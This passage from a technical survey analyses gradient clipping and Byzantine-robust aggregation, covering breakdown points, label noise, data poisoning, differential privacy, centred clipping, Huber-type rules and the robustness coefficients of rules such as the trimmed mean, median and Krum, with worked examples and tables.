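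Bounding the score does not secure a breakdown point of one half here. Suppose the corrupted examples try to drive θ to infinity along a unit vector v. Far from the solution, clipping shortens nearly every honest gradient to length C. But an honest gradient points along its own input x, so only a fraction |xᵀv|/‖x‖ of its force acts along v. The attacker can choose inputs that lie exactly along v, so that the whole of C acts in that direction. If a is the average honest fraction, for the v that makes it smallest, the attacker wins once ε exceeds (1 − ε)a. The breakdown point is therefore

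a/(1 + a)

For inputs spread evenly over all directions, the breakdown point is 50% with one coefficient, 39% with two, 21% with ten and 7.4% with a hundred. The threshold C cancels out, so lowering it does not help. Marusic and colleagues warned of this problem with several dimensions. In mean estimation, distant honest gradients all point the same way, so a is 1 and the breakdown point stays at 50%.

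### Hampel's optimal score

Clipping the raw gradient is a simple way to bound the influence function, but it is not generally the most efficient one. Hampel asked which score gives the most precise estimate when no data are corrupted, among all those that keep the gross-error sensitivity below a chosen limit c. His 1968 thesis answered this for one parameter, and the textbook he co-wrote in 1986 covers several. If s is the ordinary score, the optimal one is

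ψ = clip_c(A(s − a))

where a is now a vector and A a matrix, both calculated from the assumed distribution of honest data.

Subtracting the term a recentres the score so that the clipped version averages zero at the correct parameters. Without this step, clipping can shift the solution even when no data are corrupted. For exponentially distributed data with mean 1, clipping the deviations at 1 gives an estimated mean of 0.84. Marusic and colleagues propose a similar correction for Bayesian estimates based on robust losses.

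The matrix A rescales the score to measure its effect on the parameters. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.001, ordinary clipping allows a gradient of length 1 along either parameter, although it shifts the parameter with curvature 0.001 a thousand times as far. Hampel's score clips after this rescaling, so the limit c applies directly to the influence function. The limit must be large enough, because no consistent estimator can have an arbitrarily small sensitivity.

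Neither correction is practical for a large network. With a million parameters, A has 10¹² entries, and both A and a change during training. Computing them also requires a model of the honest data, which the learner usually doesn't have. Ordinary per-example clipping in effect sets A to the identity and a to zero.

### When the loss is not convex

If the loss has several minima, corrupted data can shift one of them. If a large enough share of the data is corrupted, that minimum can disappear, and training then ends up somewhere else.

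If training settles at a point when a share ε of the examples is corrupted, the clipped gradients of the clean and corrupted examples must cancel there. The corrupted examples contribute at most εC to the average gradient, where C is the clipping threshold, so the average clipped gradient of the clean examples has norm at most εC/(1 − ε). With 1% corrupted, this bound is C/99. For a convex loss that curves strongly around its minimum, only points close to the minimum satisfy the bound, but a neural network's loss may have many widely separated regions that satisfy it.

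Suppose a model with one parameter has two minima separated by a low ridge, and the average honest clipped gradient on the ridge has magnitude at most 0.02C. If just under 2% of the examples are corrupted, and their clipped gradients all push the parameter towards the second minimum with magnitude C, they can carry it across the ridge. The influence function at the first minimum does not measure this risk, and may be very small if that minimum is sharply curved.

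There may not even be a loss function that training with clipping minimises. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of one example's loss and u is the direction of its gradient g, the derivative of the clipped gradient is

(C/‖g‖)(I − uuᵀ)H

when g is longer than C. The derivative of a true gradient is always a symmetric matrix, but this product generally is not. Generalised linear models are an exception, because H then stretches only along u and the product is zero. For a neural network, the usual argument that each sufficiently small step lowers some fixed loss no longer applies.

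### Why private training clips gradients

Per-example clipping is often used for purposes other than handling corruption, such as differential privacy. Differential privacy is a formal standard that requires the distribution of an algorithm's output to change only slightly when one person's record changes. Private training usually achieves this by clipping each example's gradient, averaging the results, and adding random noise to the average. The noise has to hide the largest difference that one record can make to the average, which privacy researchers call the sensitivity. For N gradients clipped at C, the sensitivity is 2C/N.

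In the algorithm that Brown and colleagues analyse, T steps on N examples require Gaussian noise in every parameter with variance

2TC²/(ρN²)

where ρ is the privacy budget, and a smaller ρ means stricter privacy. With 10,000 examples, ten steps and ρ = 0.015, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.0037C. Clipping only the overall average would leave a sensitivity of 2C, and the noise would have to be 10,000 times larger. With no clipping at all, one record could make an unlimited difference and no amount of noise would be enough.

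Privacy sensitivity bounds how far changing one whole record can move the average gradient in a single step, for every possible data set. Gross-error sensitivity applies to the finished model. It assumes a particular distribution of honest data and an infinitesimal share of corruption, and it includes the factor M⁻¹. If the model with the flat parameter has 1,000 training examples, changing one of them moves the average gradient in any single step by at most 0.002, but over a long enough run it can shift the flat parameter by about 1. Private training accounts for this accumulation by adding more noise as the number of steps T grows.

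A privacy guarantee also gives some protection against corrupted data, but that protection weakens quickly as the number of corrupted records grows. In the strictest form of differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is e (about 2.7), changing ten records can multiply the probability by up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000). A guarantee that is strong for individuals may therefore give almost no protection against a coordinated group.

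### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels are the most common corruption in practice, and clipping helps less against them than the bound on the score suggests. In binary logistic regression, the gradient has length (1 − p)·‖x‖, where p is the probability the model gives the label in the data. Bounded inputs already limit this length, as in softmax regression, but a mislabelled example still has a large gradient compared with the others once the model fits the correct labels well.

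If the model gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, a correctly labelled example has a gradient of length 0.018‖x‖ and a mislabelled one has a gradient of length 0.982‖x‖, about 55 times as long. Clipping at 0.1‖x‖ reduces the ratio to 5.6. The mislabelled example's gradient stays at this threshold however low the probability of its label is under the model.

Menon and colleagues study per-example clipping in a linear classifier with inputs of equal length, where clipping again amounts to making the loss linear beyond a threshold. They prove that, for any threshold, there is a data set that a straight line can separate perfectly, but where random label flips make the best classifier under the clipped loss no better than guessing. Their proof uses an earlier result by Long and Servedio about convex losses. This is a worst case, and they expect clipping to do better on real data.

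They also ran a test on data of this kind with 45% of the labels flipped, and both the ordinary logistic loss and its clipped version did badly. This adds little to the proof, because they clipped the slope of the loss at 1. The slope of the standard logistic loss never reaches 1, so clipping it there has no effect.

Their remedy is to clip only one factor of the gradient. The loss −log p has slope −1/p with respect to p, and they cap the size of this slope at a constant τ. They leave the other factor, which describes how p depends on the parameters, unchanged. This factor becomes very small when p is close to zero, so an example with a very implausible label has almost no influence. With τ = 2, the mislabelled example above has a gradient of length 0.035‖x‖, only twice that of a correctly labelled one. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) gives the same explanation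 for the method's robustness. The new loss is not convex, so a single minimum is no longer guaranteed.

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on a deep network by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with randomly flipped labels. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Labels flipped | No clipping | Clipped batch gradient | Clipped slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
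| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

The second method clips the average gradient over a batch of 64, but the theory is about the gradients of single examples. We therefore can't infer from the poor results in that column how well per-example clipping would have done.

A more recent experiment is more favourable to clipping. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss instead of computing them directly. With 30% of the labels wrong, the clipped model reached 73.7% test accuracy and beat the unclipped one, and its advantage lasted until half of the labels were wrong. Clipping affected mislabelled examples significantly more often than the rest, as one would expect if it works by limiting their influence. But the paper suggests that clipping also reduces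 the weight of ambiguous and other hard-to-fit examples. This may be harmful when those examples are correctly labelled and belong to a group that the training data barely cover.

### Outliers in ordinary training data

Per-example clipping can help even when nobody has corrupted the data. Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

| Method | Test accuracy | Training time |
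|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 57.96% | 119 minutes |
| Clipped batch gradient | 58.84% | 122 minutes |
| Clipped example gradients | 64.64% | 162 minutes |

Per-example clipping took longer because it involves computing the length of every example's gradient, but it was well ahead after 119 minutes. Batch clipping made little difference, since only about 0.13% of the batch gradients exceeded its threshold. Other thresholds did no better. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few examples had very large gradients, which averaging masked before batch clipping was applied. On GPT-2, the extra computing time outweighed the gains from per-example clipping.

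Their theory concerns heavy tails and not deliberate corruption. If E‖g‖^q is at most σ^q for some q between 1 and 2, they prove that the expected squared error of the clipped average of b gradients is at most

8σ²·b^(−2(q−1)/q)

even when the variance of the gradients is infinite. To obtain this, they let the threshold grow with an example's position in the batch, to σk^(1/q) for the kth example. In a batch of 100 with q = 2, the last example may therefore have a gradient ten times as long as the first. That is harmless when the order is random, but an attacker who could choose its position would pick the last. Their experiments on images used a constant threshold instead.

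### Poisoned data

Clipping can only weaken a poisoned example if its gradient is unusually long. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, checked whether this was the case for images of clothing. They added 100 poisoned images to 10,800 clean ones, making each by overlaying a coat on a dress and keeping the label "dress". The poisoned examples had longer gradients than the clean ones throughout training. The difference was larger when the model had already been trained on the clean data before training on the poisoned set, because the clean gradients were already small. The same effect occurs with mislabelled examples in logistic regression.

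They then tested the standard private training method, which clips each gradient and adds noise, on three kinds of model and three data sets. It halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels. It also stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen image. When the attacker could add several poisoned examples, the method raised the number needed. These benefits appeared even with settings too weak to give any meaningful privacy. Because the method combines clipping with noise, these results don't show how much clipping would achieve alone.

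The method did little against a stronger attack designed to reduce overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic. They found that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones in both length and direction, and clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction. The gradients of many poisoned examples can therefore still add up if they point the same way, even when each has length at most C.

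## Choosing the centre and threshold of clipping

Clipping can move the average gradient even when nobody has corrupted any data. Suppose nine examples have gradient −1 and a tenth has gradient 19, perhaps because the model is slightly off on common cases and badly wrong on a rare one. The mean is 1. Clipping at C = 1 leaves the nine gradients of −1 unchanged and reduces the 19 to 1, so the mean becomes −0.8 and the step has the wrong sign. Any threshold below 9 gives the step the wrong sign.

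The clipping bias is the difference between the mean of the clipped gradients and the mean of the unclipped ones. Its direction depends on how lopsided the honest gradients are. If the honest noise spreads equally in all directions around the true gradient, clipping around zero shortens the average without changing its direction. If the gradients are lopsided, adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias, because clipping still shortens the rare long gradients by the same proportion.

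A higher threshold reduces the bias, but it also lets each corrupted gradient push harder.

### When the step keeps its direction

Suppose a fraction ε of the gradients is corrupted and every gradient is clipped to length at most C. The aggregate is then (1 − ε)h + εc, where h is the average of the clipped honest gradients and c is the average of the clipped corrupted ones. Since h and c each have length at most C, corruption shifts the aggregate away from h by at most 2εC. This bound applies to one fixed set of gradients. The influence function of clipped training showed that the shift in the trained model also depends on the curvature of the loss.

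For the step to keep a positive component along the true gradient, the honest signal has to outweigh the strongest possible push against it:

(1 − ε)·⟨h, u⟩ > εC

Here u is the unit vector along the true gradient. Lowering C shrinks both the honest and the corrupted contributions, so it may not help. Suppose the noise in each honest gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient and, as is typical with many parameters, almost perpendicular to it. After clipping to length C, each honest gradient has a component of only about 0.1C along u. The condition then becomes 0.1(1 − ε) > ε, so corrupted workers can reverse the step once they make up about 9% of the total. No choice of C raises this limit. Setting C above the honest gradients' length lowers it, because only the corrupted gradients can then grow with C.

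Less noise raises the limit. With a hundred times as many examples per worker, the noise is about as large as the true gradient and the limit is 41%. Farhadkhani and colleagues have workers send momentum, a running average of their gradients, which reduces the noise in the same way.

### Moving the centre

Take the seven workers again, with honest values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and let both corrupted workers send −100. The plain average is −27.9. Clipping around zero with C = 1 gives

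(0.8 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.39

The step has the right sign but is less than half as long as it should be. Clipping alone lowers the average of the honest values only from 1.0 to 0.94, and the two corrupted values cause the rest of the shortfall.

Now suppose the server has a guess of 1.0 and clips each value's difference from it at 0.2. The honest differences are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to zero, and each corrupted worker contributes −0.2. The result is 1.0 − 0.4/7 ≈ 0.94. Clipping around a good guess allows a smaller threshold because it only has to cover the honest gradients' spread around that guess, whereas a threshold around zero has to be about as large as the gradients.

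Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, take the guess from the previous round. Their rule, centred clipping, works as follows:

1. Use the previous round's aggregate as the centre v.
2. Subtract v from each worker's gradient and clip the difference at C.
3. Average the n clipped differences and add the result to v.
4. Stop, or repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new v.

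In symbols, each pass computes

v ← v + [clip_C(g₁ − v) + … + clip_C(gₙ − v)]/n

One pass is the default. It costs little more than an average, because it needs n distances, compared with about n²/2 for Krum.

No pass can move the centre by more than C, so a small radius makes recovery from a bad start slow. With the seven workers and a radius of 0.2, a centre starting at 0 takes ten passes to reach 0.81. Repeated passes also move the centre away from a good start. From 1.0, it moves to 0.94 on the first pass and 0.92 on the second, then approaches 0.9. If the honest gradients barely change between rounds, one pass in each of several rounds has the same effect as several passes in one round.

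### Gradient steps on a Huber loss

The limit of 0.9 is the minimum of a loss function. For vectors, the Huber loss of a candidate v is the sum over workers of

½D² if D ≤ C, and C·D − ½C² if D > C

where D is the distance from v to that worker's gradient. The derivative of each term with respect to v is −clip_C(gᵢ − v), so a pass of centred clipping is exactly one gradient step of size 1/n on this loss. Two recent papers make this connection, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, and Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*.

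The loss is convex, so with a fixed radius, enough passes lead to a minimum from any starting point. After one pass, the result still depends on the starting point. This dependence is useful when the previous aggregate was accurate and harmful when it wasn't.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) had already proposed minimising this loss directly, using a modified version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. When C is close to zero, the minimiser is close to the geometric median, whereas centred clipping with a fixed number of passes returns its starting point.

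### The best radius depends on the honest spread

A short calculation shows what a good radius looks like. Let D now be the distance from the centre to the honest mean, and V the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. An honest gradient at distance x from the centre loses x − C to clipping if x exceeds C, and that is never more than x²/(4C). The average of x² is D² + V, so the clipping bias is at most (D² + V)/(4C). The corrupted gradients add at most εC. The sum of these two terms is smallest when

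C = √(D² + V)/(2√ε)

and the error after one pass is then at most εD + √ε·√(D² + V). With a tenth of the workers corrupted, a pass that starts far away removes more than half of the distance. Close to the honest mean, the error is of order √(εV), the best possible rate when the server knows only the variance.

Karimireddy and colleagues use the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 as a skewed example, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. The table gives the minimiser of the Huber loss for this density.

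| Radius C | No corruption | 10% corrupted, far below |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (median) | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| unlimited (mean) | 1.50 | no limit |

Without corruption, a larger clipping radius is always better. When a tenth of the data is corrupted, the best radius is a little below 1, and the error is still about 0.2.

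Karimireddy and colleagues saw the benefit of a large clipping radius in an experiment with no corrupted workers. They trained on handwritten digits, with each class half as common as the one before and one example per worker in each round. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum stalled at about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes. Centred clipping did better because the rare classes' gradients still contributed to its updates.

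Their theorem covers up to 10% corrupted workers. If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest gradients, the expected squared error after l passes is at most

3·(9.7ε)ˡ·(squared error of the start) + 4000·ε·ρ²

The constants, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise, are far too large for the bound to give useful numerical estimates. With 1% of the workers corrupted, the last term is 40ρ², much larger than the error from choosing one honest gradient at random. The bound is more useful for showing that the lasting error is proportional to ε, so it disappears when no worker is corrupted. Their proof also gives a tighter bound of 8εB² + 22ερ² for a single pass, if the starting point is independent of the current gradients and has expected squared error B².

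The radius in the proof is the real obstacle. Its square is

C² = 4(1 − ε)(4ρ² + (4/3)B²)/(√3·ε)

or about (10.5ρ)² when ε = 0.1 and B = ρ. The server knows neither ρ nor B. It can't estimate the spread with an ordinary variance, because the corrupted values enter that too. For the seven workers with two at −100, the variance of all the values is about 100,000 times that of the honest ones.

Experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues indicate that the radius may matter less in practice than this suggests, but they reveal little about the radius needed against long vectors. Centred clipping remained stable on CIFAR-10 images with radii from 0.1 to 1,000 and one to five passes. However, a radius of 1,000 probably clipped almost nothing, and Wang and colleagues point out that the attacks used vectors no longer than the honest ones.

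### Heavy-tailed gradients

The analysis so far assumes that gradient noise has finite variance. In language-model training, the noise can be so heavy-tailed that this assumption is doubtful, and plain stochastic gradient descent may then fail even without corruption. Clipping restores a guarantee but has a drawback, which *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) quantifies precisely.

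Suppose the noise satisfies E‖g − μ‖^q ≤ σ^q for some q above 1 and at most 2, and the true gradient μ is no longer than C/2. Clipping around zero then gives

bias ≤ σ^q/C^(q−1)

mean squared error of one clipped gradient ≤ 1.5·σ^q·C^(2−q)

For q = 1.5, making the threshold four times as large halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the squared error. Averaging over many steps reduces the random error but not the bias, so the threshold should be larger for longer planned runs. For smooth convex losses, if the threshold is proportional to K^(1/q) for a run of K steps, the excess loss falls as K^(−(q−1)/q), up to logarithmic factors. Taking 1,000 times as many steps therefore reduces the excess loss about 32-fold when q = 2 and tenfold when q = 1.5.

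These bounds hold with high probability, not just on average. Nekrasova and colleagues also replace the moment condition with a weaker one, that the probability of the noise vector's norm exceeding x is at most (σ/x)^q. This allows distributions whose qth moment is infinite. The rates stay the same except for an extra logarithmic factor at q = 2.

If the clipping threshold doesn't depend on the length of the run, the loss stops improving at a level set by the clipping bias. There is a matching lower bound for noise whose scale doesn't depend on the gradient, so a better analysis could not remove this limit. Many practitioners use a fixed threshold anyway.

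When a share ε of the gradients is corrupted, the threshold C cannot be raised indefinitely, because the corrupted gradients can shift the estimate by about εC. Balancing this shift against the bias bound gives a threshold of about σ/ε^(1/q) and an error of order σ·ε^(1−1/q). With 1% corruption, the error is about 0.1σ for q = 2, 0.22σ for q = 1.5 and 0.46σ for q = 1.2, so the same share of corrupted gradients can cause a larger error when the honest gradients have heavier tails.

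### Thresholds set from the gradients received

Several methods avoid relying on the unknown variance by using ranks, which a minority can shift only by a limited amount. Gaucher and colleagues recompute the clipping radius C at every pass. The server sorts the n distances from the current centre, sets C to the 2f-th largest, and sums the clipped differences as before, but divides by n − f instead of n.

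For the seven workers with two at −100 and a starting centre of 0, the fourth-largest distance from the centre is 1.1. The first pass uses this distance as the clipping radius and moves the centre to 0.54. The second pass uses a radius of 0.56 and moves the centre to 0.76, and later passes approach 0.9. The radius shrinks as the centre improves, and the method does not need a variance as input.

The proof is short. Among the 2f largest distances, at least f belong to honest workers, so at least f honest gradients lie at distance C or more. The corrupted workers push with a total force of at most f·C, which these honest distances can cover. What clipping removes from the honest gradients and what the corrupted ones add therefore come to no more than the sum of at most 2f honest distances. After dividing by n − f, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

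new squared error ≤ [2f/(n − f)]·(D² + V)

Repeating this gives a robustness coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) if fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted. Wang and colleagues analyse centred clipping with a radius computed from the true D and V, and their coefficient stays finite for corrupted fractions up to one half. The table compares both coefficients with the bound for the geometric median and with the lowest coefficient any rule can have.

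| Corrupted share | Radius from ranks | Radius from true D and V | Geometric median | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 14 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 40% | no guarantee | 79 | 36 | 2.0 |

Knowing the honest variance thus extends the range of the guarantee, but the rank-based radius has the better bound when fewer than about 32% of the workers are corrupted. The server still has to know f, or an upper limit on it.

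Zhao and colleagues instead remove the need for ε by setting the threshold to a constant times √(d/b), up to a logarithmic factor. This is roughly the length of the noise in an honest worker's average of b examples, so few honest gradients are long enough to clip. For a fixed number of parameters, the error is of order ε/√b + 1/√(nb), the same as for the trimmed mean. As with the trimmed mean, this requires exponential tails, and the constant depends on the scale of the noise. Workers with fewer examples get a larger threshold, because an honest average of few examples can easily land far from the others.

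A single machine that processes a stream of examples has no group of workers to rank, but it can rank gradients over time. In *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, Merad and Gaïffas (2023) clip each gradient at a quantile of the honest gradients' lengths. They estimate this quantile from a rolling record of recent lengths, so the threshold follows the gradients as they shrink or grow during training. For strongly convex losses, clipping at the (1 − ε) quantile leaves the parameters within order ε^(1−1/q) of the optimum, which matches the rate from the balancing argument above.

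This result has two limitations. First, the corrupted share that the theorem allows depends on how evenly the loss curves. If the curvature is 100 times as large in one direction as in another, the theorem requires the share to be below 1%, even in the most favourable case. Second, the theorem uses the exact quantile of the honest gradient lengths, but the rolling record also includes corrupted lengths. If 5% of the gradients are corrupted and very long, the 90% quantile of the record is the 94.7% quantile of the honest lengths. If 10% are, it is close to the longest honest length, which may be very large when the tails are heavy.

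A server can also clip adaptively before applying another rule, such as the trimmed mean. A fixed threshold would break that rule's guarantee. If every honest worker sends 10 and C = 1, the honest values have no spread, so a finite robustness coefficient requires the output to be exactly 10, but clipping reduces each of these values to 1. Setting C to the length of the (f + 1)-th longest gradient avoids this. At most f gradients can be longer than the longest honest gradient, so C never exceeds that gradient's length. When all honest gradients have the same length, clipping leaves them unchanged.

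### Does a Huber rule stay biased?

Wang and colleagues object to the whole family of Huber-type rules because these limit the influence of a distant gradient but never remove it. Corrupted workers who all push in the same direction therefore always shift the result, even when they are obvious outliers. In one of their examples, ten honest points are scattered around (0, 0) and nine corrupted points around (10, 10). The Huber iteration moves away from the honest mean even when it starts there, as it did in the example with seven workers.

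Their replacement is the truncated-quadratic loss, which is ½D² up to distance C and constant beyond it. Each pass ignores the gradients farther than C from the centre and uses the rest at full length. They set C² to (1 − ε)/ε times an estimate of D² + V. For this estimate, they use the coordinate-wise median as the honest mean and the median distance from that median as the spread in each coordinate. The next table shows the results of using this radius for the seven workers, with repeated passes starting from the median.

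| Both corrupted workers send | Median | Huber | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The new rule recovers the honest mean exactly when the corrupted values are −100, but it is the worst of the three when they are 0.81. In that case, the corrupted values make the estimated spread smaller, so the rule discards the honest 1.1 and 1.2 and keeps both corrupted values at full weight. The new loss is also not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

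Clipping is biased, but the bias is smaller than it sounds. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for it when the radius is set from the true D and V. The squared bias is V·ε/(1 − 2ε) if every honest gradient lies within the radius and all the corrupted ones pull in the same direction. This equals the lower bound in the earlier table, which is the error that no rule can avoid on its worst inputs. A rule that drops obvious outliers can do better on those outliers, but not in the worst case, and Wang and colleagues prove the same coefficient for their own rule as for Huber.

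Their experiments show the same division. In tests on handwritten digits, six of 20 workers were corrupted and half of the data was sorted by label. When the corrupted workers sent long vectors designed to reverse the average, the truncated-quadratic rule reached 96.4% accuracy and Huber reached 80.2%. Under a bit-flipping attack, the truncated-quadratic rule kept 95.4%, while Huber fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing. Huber did better under two attacks that use inconspicuous vectors, by 95.1% to 93.4% and by 96.3% to 95.0%.

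Bias alone probably doesn't explain Huber's worst results. The formula predicts more bias with more corrupted workers, but on CIFAR-10 under the reversing attack, Huber's accuracy was 11% with two of the 25 workers corrupted and 42% with four. The choice of radius or the number of passes, which Wang and colleagues fixed at ten, may have contributed.

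## Maximum bias and the number of dimensions

Maximum bias as defined so far assumes a particular distribution of honest gradients, such as a Gaussian. The robustness coefficient κ, which the previous section used to compare clipping radii, covers every possible set of honest gradients at once. *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines it for an aggregation rule F as

κ = sup of ‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² / V_S

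The supremum runs over all vectors g₁, …, gₙ and all groups S of n − f workers. For each group, ḡ_S is the average of its gradients, and V_S is their average squared distance from ḡ_S. The server can't identify the honest workers, so the rule has to come close to the average of every group that might be honest. If κ is 0.25, the error is at most half the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their mean.

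*Fixing by Mixing* earlier defined a rule as (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is at most κ·V_S for every such group. A rule that satisfies this for one κ also satisfies it for any larger κ, so a published value might be larger than necessary because the proof is loose. The newer definition takes the smallest κ that works, so the older values are upper bounds on it.

For our seven workers, V_S is 0.02 and two corrupted workers can shift the median by 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5. With other honest values, the median's ratio can be as high as 1.5.

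Because the definition divides by V_S, a rule has a finite κ only if it returns the common value exactly whenever n − f gradients agree. Clipping around zero with a fixed threshold doesn't always do this, so its κ is infinite, even though no corrupted worker can move its output far.

### A limit no rule can beat

Suppose 16 of 20 workers send 0, the other four send 1, and up to four of the 20 may be corrupted. If the four that sent 1 are corrupted, the honest gradients are all 0, so any rule with a finite κ has to return 0. But the four corrupted workers may instead be among those that sent 0. The honest gradients are then twelve 0s and four 1s, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. Returning 0 therefore gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance.

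With f workers at 1 and the rest at 0, the second honest group has mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

for every aggregation rule. The limit is about 0.01 when 1% of the workers are corrupted, 0.33 at 20% and 4.5 at 45%, and it grows without bound as the share approaches 50%.

### The coefficients of the rules

In the table below, x stands for f/(n − 2f), and the last two columns are for 20 workers, four of them corrupted. The bound for the Huber rule comes from Gaucher and colleagues, those for Krum and MultiKrum from *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and the other three from *Fixing by Mixing*.

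| Rule | Published upper bound | Its value | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, f values from each end | 6x(1 + x) | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| Huber rule with radius from ranks | 2f/(n − 3f) | 1.0 | 0.33 to 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + x)² | 7.1 | 1.29 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + x)² | 7.1 | 1.29 to 7.1 |
| Krum | 5.83(1 + x) | 7.8 | 1.29 to 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | (1 + √(2x) + x/√(1 + x))² | 4.4 | 1.33 to 4.4 |
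| Median-of-means by coordinate, ten pairs | none | none | 3.0 |
| Plain average | none | none | infinite |

*Byzantine Machine Learning* lists the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems, but a short calculation gives both. With one parameter, raising a corrupted value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the worst case has all f corrupted values at one extreme. The server then discards them and the f honest values at the other end, and averages the remaining n − 2f honest values. Dropping f of the n − f honest values shifts their average most, relative to their variance, when the dropped values are all equal and the kept values are all equal. The squared shift is then f/(n − 2f) times the variance, so the trimmed mean attains the universal limit.

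With several parameters, the squared errors and the variances both add up over the coordinates. *Fixing by Mixing* uses this to show that a coordinate-wise rule has the same coefficient in any number of dimensions.

For the median of 20 values with four corrupted ones at the top, the worst arrangement has nine honest workers at 0 and seven at 1. If the corrupted workers also send 1, the median is 1, while the honest mean is 0.4375. The squared error is then 1.29 times the honest variance. For any even n, this coefficient is (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). Krum and the geometric median also return 1 for these values, because a majority of the workers sent it, so their coefficients are at least 1.29 too.

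MultiKrum has a different weakness. If four workers send −1, twelve send 0 and four send a value just below 1, MultiKrum with m = 16 drops the four values at −1, because their scores are very slightly higher than those of the values near 1, and returns about 0.25. If the workers near 1 are the corrupted ones, the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is then 1.33 times the honest variance, which is four times the universal limit.

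With median-of-means, if the four corrupted workers fall in different pairs, they control four of the ten averages. If they make those four huge, the median is the mean of the two highest averages from the clean pairs. If the four honest workers in those two pairs send 1 and the other twelve honest workers send 0, the output is 1, while the honest mean is 0.25.

The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds don't prove that MultiKrum is better. MultiKrum's upper bound falls as m rises, but with 20 workers it is below Krum's only when m is at least 10. The bound is also loose when few workers are corrupted. It goes to 1 as f/n goes to zero, although with f = 0 and m = n the rule is the plain average and has no error.

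One aggregator can have a lower κ than another but a higher bias on typical data. When gradients are Gaussian and a fifth of the workers are corrupted, the maximum bias is 0.32σ for the median and 0.42σ for a trimmed mean that discards a fifth of the values from each end. The trimmed mean nevertheless has the lower κ, because its error can reach 0.58 standard deviations on its worst data, compared with 1.13 for the median on its own worst data. The median does badly when nearly half of the honest workers disagree with the rest, which is more likely when the workers hold different data than when they sample from the same source.

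### When the server misjudges f

The trimmed mean, Krum and the Huber rule with a rank-based radius all need f as an input, and nobody tells the server its value. Overestimating f does not void a guarantee. If a rule has coefficient κ for four corrupted workers, the same κ holds for two, because the average of 18 honest gradients is also the average over all the groups of 16 that one can pick from them. But the guarantee is then weaker than it needs to be. If the trimmed mean discards k values from each end and only f ≤ k workers are corrupted, the argument above gives a coefficient of

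k/(n − f − k)

With 20 workers and k = 4, this is 0.33 when four workers are corrupted and still 0.25 when none are, because trimming alone can distort the average of lopsided honest gradients. Setting k = 9, the largest possible value, leaves only the two middle values, so the rule becomes the median. The figure is then 1.29 with four corrupted workers and 0.82 with none.

Underestimating f is more dangerous, and how much more depends on the rule. Suppose the server assumes four corrupted workers out of 20.

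- The trimmed mean breaks down at five, one more than it trims from each end.
- MultiKrum with m = 16 also breaks down at five, because only 15 honest gradients are left to fill the average.
- Krum, in the version that *Byzantine Machine Learning* analyses, survives five and breaks down at six.
- The Huber rule with a rank-based radius survives seven, because it takes the eighth-largest distance as its radius, and seven workers cannot control that.

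Corrupted workers can make Krum fail by cooperating. In one example, 14 honest workers send 0, five corrupted workers send 1,000 and a sixth sends 100. Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its 16 nearest gradients, counting itself, and returns the one with the lowest score. An honest gradient's 16 nearest include the 100 and one of the 1,000s, so it scores 100² + 1,000² = 1,010,000. The gradient at 100 scores 14 × 100² + 900² = 950,000, so Krum returns 100. The attacker can move the output as far as they like by multiplying all the corrupted values by the same factor.

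The coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't require a guess at the number of corrupted workers. The coordinate-wise median's coefficient is 1.29 with four corrupted workers, 1.5 with five and 1.8 with six. In practice, a coefficient that rises gradually may be more useful than a lower one that holds only up to a guessed number of corrupted workers.

### Lowering the coefficient by mixing

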